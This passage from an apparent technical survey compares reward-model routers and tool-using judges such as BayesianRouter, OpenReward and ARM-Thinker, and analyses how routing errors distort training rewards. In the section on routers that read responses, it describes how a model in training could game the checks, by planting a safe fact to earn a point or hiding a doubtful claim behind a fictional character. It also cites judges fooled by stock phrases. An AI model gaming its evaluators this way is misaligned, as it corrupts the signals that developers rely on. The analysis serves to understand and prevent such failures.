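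The router did slightly worse than random choice on precise instructions, the part that tests hard constraints. It also missed much of Skywork's advantage in mathematics. A fixed table that assigned mathematics and precise instructions to Skywork, safety to GRM-gemma2-2B and the rest to GRM-Llama3.2-3B would have beaten the router on every part except factuality. The right entries for such a table would not be known in advance, but a developer could estimate them from a few hundred labelled pairs of each kind.

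To test the online part, Wu and Lu replayed the same RewardBench 2 pairs as if they came from DPO training. The reward model that the full BayesianRouter chose was right 88.2% of the time. The offline part alone reached 87.9%, the best single model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, 87.7%, the online part alone 85.7%, LASER 85.5% and random choice 84.5%. Online learning therefore added about nine correct pairs when it started from the offline vectors, but without them it was less accurate than using the best single model throughout.

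### What the online feedback measures

Nobody labels the pairs during real DPO training, so both systems need a substitute for the truth, and both use the negative of the DPO loss. Let m measure how far training has so far moved the language model towards response A and away from response B:

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

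where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the frozen earlier version that DPO compares it with, and β is a constant. If the reward model picks A, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If it picks B, the loss is log(1 + eᵐ). At any given moment, then, a reward model earns better feedback by picking the response towards which the language model has already moved. Whether that response is correct does not enter the formula.

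At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69 whichever response the reward model picks. Suppose after some training m is 1 in favour of the long biography of Qomolangma with the wrong year. A reward model that picks it gets a loss of 0.31, and one that picks the short, correct biography gets 1.31. The router then becomes less likely to use the reward model that picked the correct biography.

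Nguyen and colleagues measure the loss after the language model has trained on the batch, so their feedback also favours labels that are easy to learn. They take a low loss as a sign that a reward model gives informative and consistent rankings.

Wu and Lu acknowledge that the feedback might favour reward models that agree with a flawed language model, but they consider the risk small for two reasons. Such a reward model can keep its loss low only on a narrow range of responses, and training soon moves the language model out of that range because Thompson sampling keeps trying other reward models. Good reward models also tend to be consistent, which lowers the loss over time. The first argument holds only if the other reward models lack the same flaw, and many reward models share a preference for length. Consistency is also an unreliable sign of quality, because a model that always picks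 the longer response is perfectly consistent.

In the replay test, the online part alone beat random choice by 1.2 points, which suggests that the feedback contains some information about correctness. One likely reason is that the reward models were right on most pairs. A language model trained on mostly correct labels moves mostly towards correct responses, so agreeing with it is better than guessing.

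Part of the weakness comes from comparing losses across different pairs, because a low loss may only mean that the pair was easy. Wu and Lu subtract each loss from the batch average, which does not fully solve this. In another version, they ran all four reward models on every pair and gave the selected model credit if its loss was no higher than the average of the four. Accuracy without the offline stage rose from 85.7% to 87.7%. Using three randomly chosen models for the comparison gave 87.4%. Both versions give up most of the computation that routing was meant to save.

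LASER's average accuracy fell from 76.3 to 73.9 when Nguyen and colleagues replaced the loss with a more direct measure of the truth, the difference in correctness between the preferred and rejected responses. That difference is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong, which may have left the bandit with too little to learn from. They also warn that a reward model built on the same base as the language model in training could get undeserved credit, because language models tend to favour their own output.

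BayesianRouter's offline labels come from outside the training loop, but their influence fades as feedback accumulates. A developer could slow this by reducing the starting variance, or could add a small stream of freshly labelled pairs during training.

Another design does not learn from the loss. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a fast reward model for pairs it is confident about and sends the rest to a stronger, more expensive LLM judge. At the same cost, this beat calling the judge at random. The rule depends on the reward model being uncertain when it is wrong, so errors caused by a confident preference for long responses would never reach the judge.

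### Applying the same methods to modules

One of LASER's experiments comes close to routing among checks. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the four reward models with eight automatic measures of step-by-step reasoning, such as faithfulness to the question, informativeness and hallucination. Llama-3-8B then averaged 74.7 on the three reasoning datasets, only slightly more than the 74.4 it averaged when trained on informativeness alone, the best single measure. The bandit helped more when some measures were poor. When they added measures that correlate poorly with human judgment, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.13% with LASER and by 2.15% when training used each measure in turn.

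These measures always return a score, and LASER needs only one at a time. The biography of Qomolangma within 100 words needs both a fact check and a word count, but a Bradley–Terry head that ranks modules would have to choose between them. BayesianRouter's second head is a better starting point because it predicts separately whether each evaluator is right. A router could use such predictions to call every module whose predicted accuracy on the pair is high enough, or call no module if none qualifies.

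The offline records would also need a third value, for ties, alongside success and mistake. If neither response breaks a constraint, the constraint module gives both the same score. Recording that tie as a mistake would teach the router to avoid a module that works, while recording it as a success would teach the router to call the module when it isn't needed. The labelled pairs would also have to include enough cases where each module applies. If the router reads the responses, the model in training can influence which checks are applied to it.

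The online feedback would be the hardest part to carry over. Suppose a language model has learned to write long responses, and a word count picks the shorter of two because the instruction sets a limit. This label conflicts with what the model has learned, so the loss is high and the router becomes less likely to call the word count. The same would happen to a fact check that rejects a claim the model favours, unless the router also gets feedback from a source that can determine which response was right.

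## OpenReward and ARM-Thinker: one trained model that chooses its own tools

In OpenReward and ARM-Thinker, one trained model chooses the tools, reads their results and gives the verdict, with no separate router or judger. Themis, a 2023 reward model, also used tools, but it learned to use them by imitating worked examples. The two newer systems learn mainly through reinforcement learning on cases with known correct verdicts, so their reward depends on whether the verdict was right. BayesianRouter's online feedback, by contrast, can favour an evaluator for agreeing with the language model being trained.

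### How OpenReward judges a pair

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge for long answers to questions that need outside knowledge. The answers in its test pairs are more than six times as long as those in RewardBench.

The judge starts from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It reads the question and both answers and reasons in text. When it needs evidence, it writes a search query, and the system adds the results to the model's context. The model then searches again or gives its verdict, A or B.

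Under the prompt's routing rule, the model should search scientific papers on arXiv for research-oriented questions and Wikipedia for everyday questions. If two attempts turn up nothing useful, it should stop searching and decide.

Given the two biographies of Qomolangma, the model could search Wikipedia for the first ascent, find 1953 and reject the answer that gives 1951. It has no code for counting words, so it would have to judge by reading whether each biography keeps to the 100-word limit.

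### Credit for the right tool

During training, the model makes five attempts at each pair, and GRPO compares their rewards. The reward for one attempt is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} + \operatorname{sign}(R_{\mathrm{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

R_EM (exact match) is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_tool is 1 if the model chooses the correct tool and 0 otherwise. The sign function is 1 when R_EM is positive and 0 otherwise, so a wrong verdict gets no reward, however well the model searched. The weight λ is 0.5.

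Hu and colleagues compared this reward with one that ignores tools and one that credits the right tool whatever the verdict.

| Attempt | Verdict only | OpenReward | Tool credit without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, right tool | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right verdict, no search | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, right tool | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong verdict, no search | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the verdict-only reward, the model stopped searching and judged from memory, and its accuracy dropped noticeably. Hu and colleagues call this lazy searching. With unconditional credit, the model searched too much in both training and testing, because it was rewarded for searching even when its verdict was wrong.

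The reward used to train OpenReward still encourages some needless searches. If the model can already tell which answer is better, searching the right collection raises its reward from 1 to 1.5 without changing the verdict.

Doubling λ to 1 lowered accuracy from 89.60% to 86.90%. Hu and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant and conclude that the weight matters little. But if both figures cover all 2,000 pairs in their test sets, the gap is 54 pairs, which is more than chance would usually produce.

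Hu and colleagues do not explain how they label the right tool. The simplest label would be the source of the question. They generated each question from a document, so they knew whether it came from Wikipedia or a scientific paper, and the rule in the prompt makes the same distinction. If that is the label, the tool term trains the model to recognize a subject area, which is close to what CGPO's table of categories does. A useless query would earn full credit as long as it went to the right collection. The prompt also has no rule for medical questions, which make up half of the test pairs.

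The penalty for a wrong tool is also unclear. The definition assigns 0 to a wrong choice, but Hu and colleagues list a lowest possible reward of −0.5 for the unconditional version, which is possible only if a wrong choice is penalized. In that case, a right verdict with the wrong tool would earn 0.5, less than a right verdict with no search.

### Pairs written with and without the source

Hu and colleagues made the training pairs without human labelling. They gave a strong language model, such as DeepSeek-V3, a document and had it write a question that the document answers. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. The answer written with the document was labelled the better one. They produced over 27,000 training pairs and the 2,000 test pairs this way.

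The method takes little work, and the labels are probably right most of the time. But they record which answer had access to the source, so a judge may learn to detect that access instead of checking facts. In one of Hu and colleagues' sample pairs, a judge could pick out the answer that had the source without searching for anything. The question is about a method for sorting French literary texts by genre. One answer opens by admitting that "the provided information does not discuss" the topic and continues from general knowledge, while the other names the 2014 competition in which the task was set.

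A case that Hu and colleagues present as a success supports the same conclusion. The model searches Wikipedia for foreign influences on Romanian culture and finds results that agree with one answer. It then picks that answer because it is more detailed and specific. Detail is a good sign of access to the source in these pairs, but elsewhere it can be invented.

The searches may also retrieve the document the better answer was based on, since the questions and the searches draw on the same kinds of sources. This makes the test easier than judging answers about recent events or obscure topics that the collections do not cover.

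### OpenReward's accuracy

The first table gives accuracy on OpenReward's own three test sets, which cover Wikipedia, scientific and medical questions. Random guessing would score 50%. RM-R1 is a judge trained to reason at length without tools.

| Judge | Tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 54.07 |
| GPT-4o | Search, by prompting | 62.80 |
| RM-R1 | None | 54.17 |
| RM-R1, trained further on OpenReward's pairs | None | 68.00 |
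| OpenReward | Search, learned | 91.33 |

The ablation gives 89.60 for the full system, perhaps because it averages the three sets differently.

If disclaimers and other surface signs were enough to judge most pairs, RM-R1 should have learned them from the same data and scored well above 68%. That it didn't is the best evidence that searching helps OpenReward. How much it helps is unclear, because the two judges were also trained differently, and Hu and colleagues attribute part of RM-R1's result to its training method.

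OpenReward's lead is much smaller on benchmarks that other researchers built.

| Judge | Training examples | PandaLM | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReward | 27,000 | 79.42 | 77.66 | 78.54 |
| RRM | 420,000 | 77.74 | 78.54 | 78.14 |
| JudgeLRM | 100,000 | 72.37 | 74.45 | 73.41 |
| RM-R1 | 72,000 | 72.71 | 68.34 | 70.52 |

OpenReward matches RRM with much less data. Hu and colleagues add that the training sets of all three competing models overlap with RewardBench, while their own hardly does. However, RRM and RM-R1 scored about 4 and 12 points higher on RewardBench in You and colleagues' survey than in Hu and colleagues' runs, which may therefore understate both models. Neither benchmark was designed to test search, and no figure shows how often OpenReward searched on them or whether it chose the right collection.

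OpenReward also chose training pairs for DPO. Before DPO, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.93 on three question-answering tests. It reached 48.03 after training on OpenReward's pairs and 47.11 after training on RM-R1's. All of OpenReward's gain came from TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, while the model stayed at about 50 on TriviaQA, the test of plain factual recall.

### ARM-Thinker's tools and training

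ARM-Thinker judges responses about images and documents. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-Thinker*, built it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Ding and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in June 2026. It has three families of tools:

- **Images.** One tool crops and enlarges a region that the model specifies.
- **Documents.** One tool searches a long document for the pages that best match a query, and another fetches a page by its number.
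- **Instructions.** Nineteen small programs each test one hard constraint, such as a range of word counts, a banned phrase or the number of decimal places in percentages.

ARM-Thinker checks instructions with nineteen ready-made programs, whereas RewardAgent's language model writes a new program each time. ARM-Thinker only has to pick the right program and supply the limits, which avoids many possible bugs, but it cannot test a constraint that the programs do not cover.

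Ding and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 40,000 general judging examples and about 6,000 examples of tool use, which stronger models had produced. They then trained it with two stages of GRPO. In the table, F is the reward for correct format, T for trying a tool, A for the right verdict and S for a successful tool call.

| Attempt | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, successful tool call | F + T | F + A + S |
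| Right verdict, failed tool call | F + T | F + A |
| Right verdict, no tool call | F | F + A |
| Wrong verdict, any tool call | F + T | F + T |
| Wrong verdict, no tool call | F | Not listed, presumably F |

Stage 1 only trains the model to call tools, whatever its verdict. Stage 2 gives the highest reward for a correct verdict with a successful tool call. Ding and colleagues describe S as credit for tool use that directly contributes to a correct verdict, but the formula only counts successful calls. Neither stage checks whether the model chose the right tool. If the model reaches the correct verdict, cropping an irrelevant corner of a photograph earns the same bonus as cropping the relevant one.

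### ARM-Thinker's gains

The table compares ARM-Thinker with the model it started from and with GPT-4o. ARMBench-VL is Ding and colleagues' own benchmark of 1,499 questions, with one part for each family of tools.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images and text) | 50.1 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (text only) | 47.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| ARMBench-VL, image details | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
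| ARMBench-VL, instructions | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| ARMBench-VL, long documents | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Average of the three benchmarks | 47.8 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

ARM-Thinker gained 16.2 points on average. Ding and colleagues write that it surpasses GPT-4o, which it does on two of the three benchmarks but not on average.

Tools account for only about 5 of the 18.5 points the trained model gained on ARMBench-VL. It scored 59.2 with its tools switched off and 64.6 with them on. On three tests of fine detail in images, tools added between 3.2 and 4.2 points.

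The untrained model got worse when Ding and colleagues gave it the same tools. On V*, one of the image tests, its accuracy fell from 75.4 to 50.3. This may also explain OpenReward's lazy searching. A model that cannot yet use evidence gains little by searching for it, so rewarding only its verdicts may teach it to stop searching before it learns to use what it finds.

### How well ARM-Thinker chooses

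The only direct measure of ARM-Thinker's tool use is the average number of calls per case. Ding and colleagues compared three rewards during reinforcement learning:

| Reward | Calls per case | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format only | About 0.7 | 77.5% |
| Fixed bonus for calling a tool | About 1.15 and rising | 78.5% |
| ARM-Thinker's reward | About 1.12, then slightly fewer | Highest of the three |

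ARM-Thinker takes the average number of tool calls levelling off at 1.12 as evidence that the model learned to call tools only when they are useful. But the difference between 1.12 and 1.15 is very small, and the reward formula suggests a simpler explanation. The bonuses depend on whether the model made at least one call, so extra calls earn nothing. This reward should therefore produce an average of slightly more than one call even if the model never learned to tell useful calls from needless ones. All the cases in this phase also came from datasets for image zooming and document search, so the model had few chances to learn when no tool is needed.

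Choosing between tool families is easy on ARMBench-VL because questions about photographs call for cropping and questions about documents call for page search. Choosing among the nineteen instruction checks is harder, and Ding and colleagues consider it the main challenge of that part. They left instruction checks out of reinforcement learning, yet the model improved most on that part, from 45.4 to 73.8. Its skill with tools evidently carried over, helped by about 1,000 instruction examples in the imitation phase. But Ding and colleagues do not report how often the model picked the right check, or its score on that part without tools.

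### What changes without a separate router

RewardAgent's router selects modules before any evidence comes in, whereas a single trained judge can use one result to decide what to look up next. ARM-Thinker often searches a document for a promising group of pages, then fetches individual pages to read closely. If OpenReward's first search on Qomolangma returned a page that listed two different heights, the model could check the height next, even if it had not planned to.

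The single judge also has no weights to set. A passage or an enlarged crop enters the model's context as evidence, and even an instruction check returns a line of text rather than a number to add up. This avoids the scale problems in RewardAgent's judger, but the trade-offs now happen inside the model. A developer who wants the word limit to count for more than a small factual error has no λ or wᵢ to change and must rewrite the prompt or retrain the model. OpenReward also returns only a choice between two answers, not a score for each.

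Mistakes are harder to trace when the same network chooses the tool, writes the query and reads the result. The record of a judgment lists every tool call, so a developer can see that the model searched Wikipedia when it should have searched scientific papers. But if the choice of tool was sensible, a wrong verdict could still come from a poor query, an unhelpful result or a misreading of a good one. Peng and colleagues could choose RewardAgent's modules by hand, leave everything else unchanged and measure the improvement. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues report such a test.

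Adding a tool to a trained judge probably also takes more work than adding one to RewardAgent, whose router needs only one more sentence in its prompt. A trained judge may ignore a tool it has never used, or misuse it, as the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B did. The developer would then need new training cases that call for the tool, and OpenReward's reward would require labels for them. ARM-Thinker's result on instruction checks suggests that about a thousand worked examples may be enough when the new tool is simple and the model can already call other tools.

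## What happens when the router chooses wrongly

RewardAgent's router decides which terms enter the reward. Each module can add a full point to the reward. That is at least ten times ArmoRM's average score gap between a good and a bad response, so one routing mistake can determine which response scores higher. The calculations below use invented scores, Peng and colleagues' weights of 1.0, and a factuality score of 0 or 1.

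### Missed, needless and wrong checks

Take the biography of Qomolangma within 100 words again, but suppose that both responses are accurate. ArmoRM gives the 150-word response 0.60 and the 80-word response 0.52. With both checks, the longer response earns 1.60 and the shorter one 2.52. If the router misses the constraint check and calls only the factuality check, the rewards are

$$r(\text{longer}) = 0.60 + 1 = 1.60 \qquad r(\text{shorter}) = 0.52 + 1 = 1.52$$

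The response that ignores the limit wins by 0.08. A missed check does no harm when the preference score favours the right response, but ArmoRM's score did so in only 59.5% of the IFBench pairs in which the worse response breaks a single constraint. The GPT-4o mini version of RewardAgent chose correctly in 78.0% of the same pairs. If its router missed the constraint check on one in ten of these instructions, accuracy would fall by about two percentage points.

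A needless check can do more damage. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a climber who secretly reached the summit of Qomolangma in 1921. One response tells the story. The other tells a similar story but interrupts it to explain that the first confirmed ascent was in 1953. ArmoRM gives them 0.58 and 0.50, and since this is fiction, the router should call nothing. But a story about a real mountain meets the broad condition for a factuality check in the router's prompt. The module finds the conflicting dates, gathers evidence for 1953 and scores the responses 0 and 1:

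$$r(\text{story}) = 0.58 + 0 = 0.58 \qquad r(\text{story with correction}) = 0.50 + 1 = 1.50$$

The user asked for an invented event, but the response that invents one loses the comparison. The module has little chance of correcting the router's mistake, because its scoring prompt contains the evidence and the two responses but not the instruction asking for fiction.

Many unnecessary checks change nothing. For example, if two limericks both pass the code that the constraint module writes to check them, each gains the same point. When the factuality module finds no contradiction, it returns an empty list. This should be equally harmless, but Peng and colleagues do not describe what the module does next. If it still has the language model rate both responses without evidence, any difference between the ratings affects the reward.

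A wrong check combines the other two errors. A user wants a poem of exactly four lines about swallows in winter. One poem has four lines and repeats the old belief that swallows sleep under the ice. The other has six lines and sends them to Africa. ArmoRM gives them 0.50 and 0.55. With the constraint check, the four-line poem wins by 1.50 to 0.55. If the router calls the factuality check instead, the four-line poem loses the point it earned for its length, and its rival gains one for ornithology:

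$$r(\text{four lines}) = 0.50 + 0 = 0.50 \qquad r(\text{six lines}) = 0.55 + 1 = 1.55$$

| Routing error | Lead of the better response with the right checks | Its lead after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missed: no word count for the biography | +0.92 | −0.08 |
| Needless: fact search on the story | +0.08 | −0.92 |
| Wrong: fact search on the poem in place of a line count | +0.95 | −1.05 |

Missed, needless and wrong checks all harm best-of-n and DPO equally. With PPO, a needless or wrong check would push a model in the wrong direction much harder than a missed one.

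*ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to oracle routing, measured the effect of a wrong check in a different kind of system. The system assigns each task to one of two language models and learns which to use from a verifier's verdicts on the finished tasks. In one experiment, a verifier for software patches judged every task. It failed all the customer-service tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark because these never produce a patch. Compared with choosing a model at random, learning from its verdicts lowered success on those tasks by 0.2 points, while learning from a suitable verifier raised it by 8.9 points.

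A verifier that fails every response gives a learner no information, so the effect was close to that of a missed check. A fact search on fiction, by contrast, consistently favours one kind of response, and a learner can pick up that preference. Raj and colleagues' learner also only chose between two existing models and did not train either.

### RewardAgent with the modules fixed in advance

Peng and colleagues estimated how much the router's mistakes hurt performance by choosing the modules themselves. In their oracle setting, they called the factuality module for every pair in RM-Bench and JudgeBench, and the constraint module for every pair in IFBench. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

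| Version and benchmark | Router chooses | Fixed module | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o mini version** | | | | |
| RM-Bench | 73.1 | 76.7 | 3.6 | 13% |
| JudgeBench | 68.2 | 70.1 | 1.9 | 6% |
| IFBench | 75.5 | 77.5 | 2.0 | 8% |
| **Llama version** | | | | |
| RM-Bench | 66.4 | 79.5 | 13.1 | 39% |
| JudgeBench | 52.9 | 73.1 | 20.2 | 43% |
| IFBench | 66.9 | 68.5 | 1.6 | 5% |

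Every score rose, and Peng and colleagues call the improvement significant for both versions. That is generous for the GPT-4o mini version, which gained only three pairs out of about 154 on JudgeBench and still makes most of its original errors on all three benchmarks. Better modules would help this version more than better routing would.

The Llama version gained far more. With fixed modules, it reached 73.1% on JudgeBench using the same language model, Llama3-8B Instruct, so the model's limited knowledge does not seem to fully explain its poor result with the router. The factuality module was evidently capable of much better verdicts, but the router either did not call it or called the constraint module alongside it. With fixed modules, the Llama version even beat the GPT-4o mini version on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, an odd result that Peng and colleagues do not explain.

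The February 2025 version of their paper contains no routing error rate, but the gains give a rough minimum. If only the modules changed between the two runs, the router had chosen something other than the fixed module for every pair whose verdict changed. On JudgeBench, the Llama version gained about 31 pairs, so its router departed from the fixed choice on at least a fifth of the pairs. On RM-Bench, it gained 101 comparisons. The router reads only the prompt, and each prompt appears in six comparisons, so it must have departed from the fixed choice on at least 17 of the 129 prompts. The true numbers are probably higher because many departures would not change the winner, although random variation between runs could account for a few of the changes.

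Not all of these departures are mistakes, because the oracle uses one module for a whole benchmark, whatever an individual item needs. An IFBench instruction may ask for a description of a volcano with three headings, and a careful router would check both the facts and the headings. The oracle checks only the headings, because IFBench's labels depend only on the constraints. A reward system that penalized a false eruption date could then lose a point on the benchmark for choosing the response that a user would prefer. Because the oracle doesn't choose a module for each item, its scores are not an upper limit, and a router that chose well for each item might beat them.

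The experiment also mixes two kinds of error. On the factual benchmarks, using only the factuality module adds any factuality checks the router missed and removes any needless constraint checks, and the scores don't show which change mattered more. This matters to developers because missed checks call for a broader condition in the router's prompt, while needless checks call for a narrower one.

Needless fact searches are the hardest error to assess, because none of the three benchmarks consists of poems, stories or matters of opinion, which often need no check.

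With little extra computation, Peng and colleagues could have measured how often RewardAgent's router chose a route that picks the right response. The router can call neither module, either one, or both, so there are only four routes. Their rewards are sums of the same three scores, so running each module once per pair is enough to calculate all four rewards and see which routes pick the right response.

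### Errors that repeat during training

A routing error spoils one choice in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning the same kind of prompt returns many times, and GRPO can turn a small error in the reward into a large one in training. Suppose a model writes four accurate biographies of Qomolangma, two within the word limit and two over it, with the same ArmoRM scores as before. With both checks, the short responses get a reward of 2.52 and the long ones 1.60. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the short responses an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. If the router misses the word count, the rewards are 1.52 and 1.60. The gap is only 0.08, but the standard deviation shrinks with it, so the short responses get an advantage of −1 and the long ones +1.

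Each group in which the router misses the limit therefore cancels one in which it catches it. If the misses were spread evenly over a tenth of all prompts with word limits, training would still favour obeying the limit, about 80% as strongly as with a router that never missed. But a prompted router's misses are more likely to be concentrated in a particular kind of instruction, such as a limit phrased as "it has to fit in one text message". For those prompts, the reward always favours the longer response, and the model can learn to ignore limits phrased that way.

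Random errors are less harmful, and developers can correct for some of their effects. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study a verifier that returns 1 or 0 and sometimes gets it wrong. Let R\* be the true reward and R̃ the verdict. The verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a right one with probability ρ₁, so the average verdict is

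$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R^*] = (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,R^* + \rho_0$$

The model assumes that the error rates are the same for every prompt and response, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how the language model wrote it. The two rates must also add up to less than 1, because otherwise a right answer is no more likely to pass than a wrong one.

Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict with an estimate of the true reward:

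$$\hat R = \frac{\tilde R - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

The forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts how strongly each response influences the update. It gives an accepted response a weight of ρ₁ and a rejected one a weight of ρ₁ − 1, so it needs only the rate of false rejections. The table shows both corrections at the error rates in the paper's main simulation, where the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones.

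| Signal used in training | If accepted | If rejected | Average for a right answer | Average for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Forward correction | 0.20 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.70 |

Right answers score higher than wrong ones in every row, including the first, so under these assumptions even the raw verdicts push training in the right direction on average, though more weakly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update. They say the corrections matter because real training uses small batches, limits the size of each step and penalizes drift from the original model. They also had to bypass GRPO's usual standardization, which would have turned both corrected signals back into the raw one, and some of the improvement may come from that change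 alone. Accuracy barely changed when they gave the forward correction false-rejection rates between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2.

The corrections helped in practice. With random errors in the reward, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MMLU fell from 60.7 to 50.0 during mathematics training. The corrected runs ended at 60.8 and 61.3. Cai and colleagues then trained four models with the errors that real verifiers make. The basic reward came from a rule that compares final answers. To estimate how often the rule rejects right answers, they sent a random 10% of its rejections to a small language model, a step they call an appeal, and multiplied the number it overturned by ten. The table gives the average chance that a single answer is correct on six mathematics benchmarks.

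| Model | Before training | Rule | LLM judge | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

Against the rule alone, the full method gained between 1.4 and 2.4 points.

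In a harder test, the simulated verifier rejected 5% of right answers in some answer formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format. Training without correction lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. This is encouraging for routing errors that fall unevenly, but in every format the verifier was still more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

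A missed check breaks that condition. If nothing counts the words, responses pass whether or not they exceed the limit, so for this property ρ₀ is 1 and ρ₁ is 0. The backward correction then divides by zero, because the verdict contains no information to recover. In RewardAgent, the result is worse than having no signal, because the preference score then decides and tends to favour the long response.

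Cai and colleagues also work out what remains when their second assumption fails. If a verifier's errors depend on features of the response that the model can change, such as its style, the update contains an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}[wG \mid R^*] = \mathbb{E}[w \mid R^*]\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid R^*] + \mathrm{Cov}(w, G \mid R^*)$$

Here w is the weight from the forward correction and G is the direction of change that makes the response more probable. The covariance is zero when errors are random, but not when they depend on the response's style, as when a needless fact search always penalizes inventive stories. The corrections do not remove this term. Cai and colleagues suggest checking whether superficial cues predict the verifier's verdicts and improving the verifier if they do.

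### When the router reads the responses

If a router reads the responses, the model being trained has some influence over which checks are run on them. This risk is greater in a system like Argos, which chooses tools for each response separately, than in BayesianRouter, which assigns one reward model to each pair of responses.

How a model could exploit such a router depends on how the system combines the results. For example, a response might have a preference score of 0.5. If the system adds up to 1 point for a check, the model could raise the reward to as much as 1.5 by getting the router to run a check that the response passes. If the check is a gate that sets the reward to zero when a response fails, the model could keep the 0.5 by getting the router to skip a check that the response would fail.

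| What happens to the response | Reward with a sum | Reward with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The check runs and the response passes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The check runs and the response fails | 0.5 | 0 |
| The check does not run | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the reward model adds up the modules' scores, a response gains by triggering a check that it can pass. For example, an opinion piece could include one safe fact, such as the height of Qomolangma, to trigger a fact search and earn the point. If the modules act as gates instead, it helps to avoid any check that the response would fail. A doubtful claim might escape the fact search if the response attributes it to a fictional character.

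This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result, but related evidence makes it plausible. Chen and colleagues' model learned to raise its factuality score by making obviously true statements. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which LLM judges accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Such phrases may well sway a router built on a language model just as easily.

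Developers could limit the problem by choosing modules for the whole group of responses. If any one of eight responses seems to need a fact search, all eight get one, so no response can earn a point that the others had no chance to earn. The responses could still avoid a check if all eight did so, and training could eventually produce that because they come from the same model.

### The right check with a weak checker

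Even a perfect router can lower accuracy if the module it calls is worse than the judgment it replaces. *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example with judges of computer use. People recorded themselves carrying out long tasks in ordinary software, and each judge had to decide whether a recording satisfied an instruction. To create failures that look like successes, Lù and colleagues had annotators write pairs of similar instructions, record both tasks, and then swap the recordings. In one failure, a logo has a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asked for, and everything else is correct.

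Direct judges received the whole recording at once, as reduced screenshots with a list of actions, while judges with tools worked inside a harness, a program that let them open files and look at chosen screenshots. When a task depends on a detail somewhere in a hundred or more steps, looking up the evidence seems the right check to choose. The table shows results on the 528 hardest cases for the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested as both kinds of judge. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

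| Model | Direct | With tools | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6 | 80.9 | +12.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5 | 49.4 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5 | 69.2 | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4 | 77.7 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6 | 52.1 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5 | 64.6 | −4.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6 | 70.4 | −7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1 | 46.8 | −13.3 |

Tools turned GPT-5.5 from a mediocre judge into the best one but made Qwen 3.6 27B worse, mainly because Qwen rejected more successful recordings. Its accuracy on those fell from 93.8% to 75.3%, while its accuracy on failures rose only from 61.5% to 65.4%. One possible reason is that it looked at few screenshots. Across the whole benchmark, where the median recording had 121 steps, it opened an average of 6.0 screenshots per recording and GPT-5.5 opened 11.9. But Claude Opus 4.7 opened only 7.8 and reached 76.0%, so the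 number of screenshots is at most part of the explanation.

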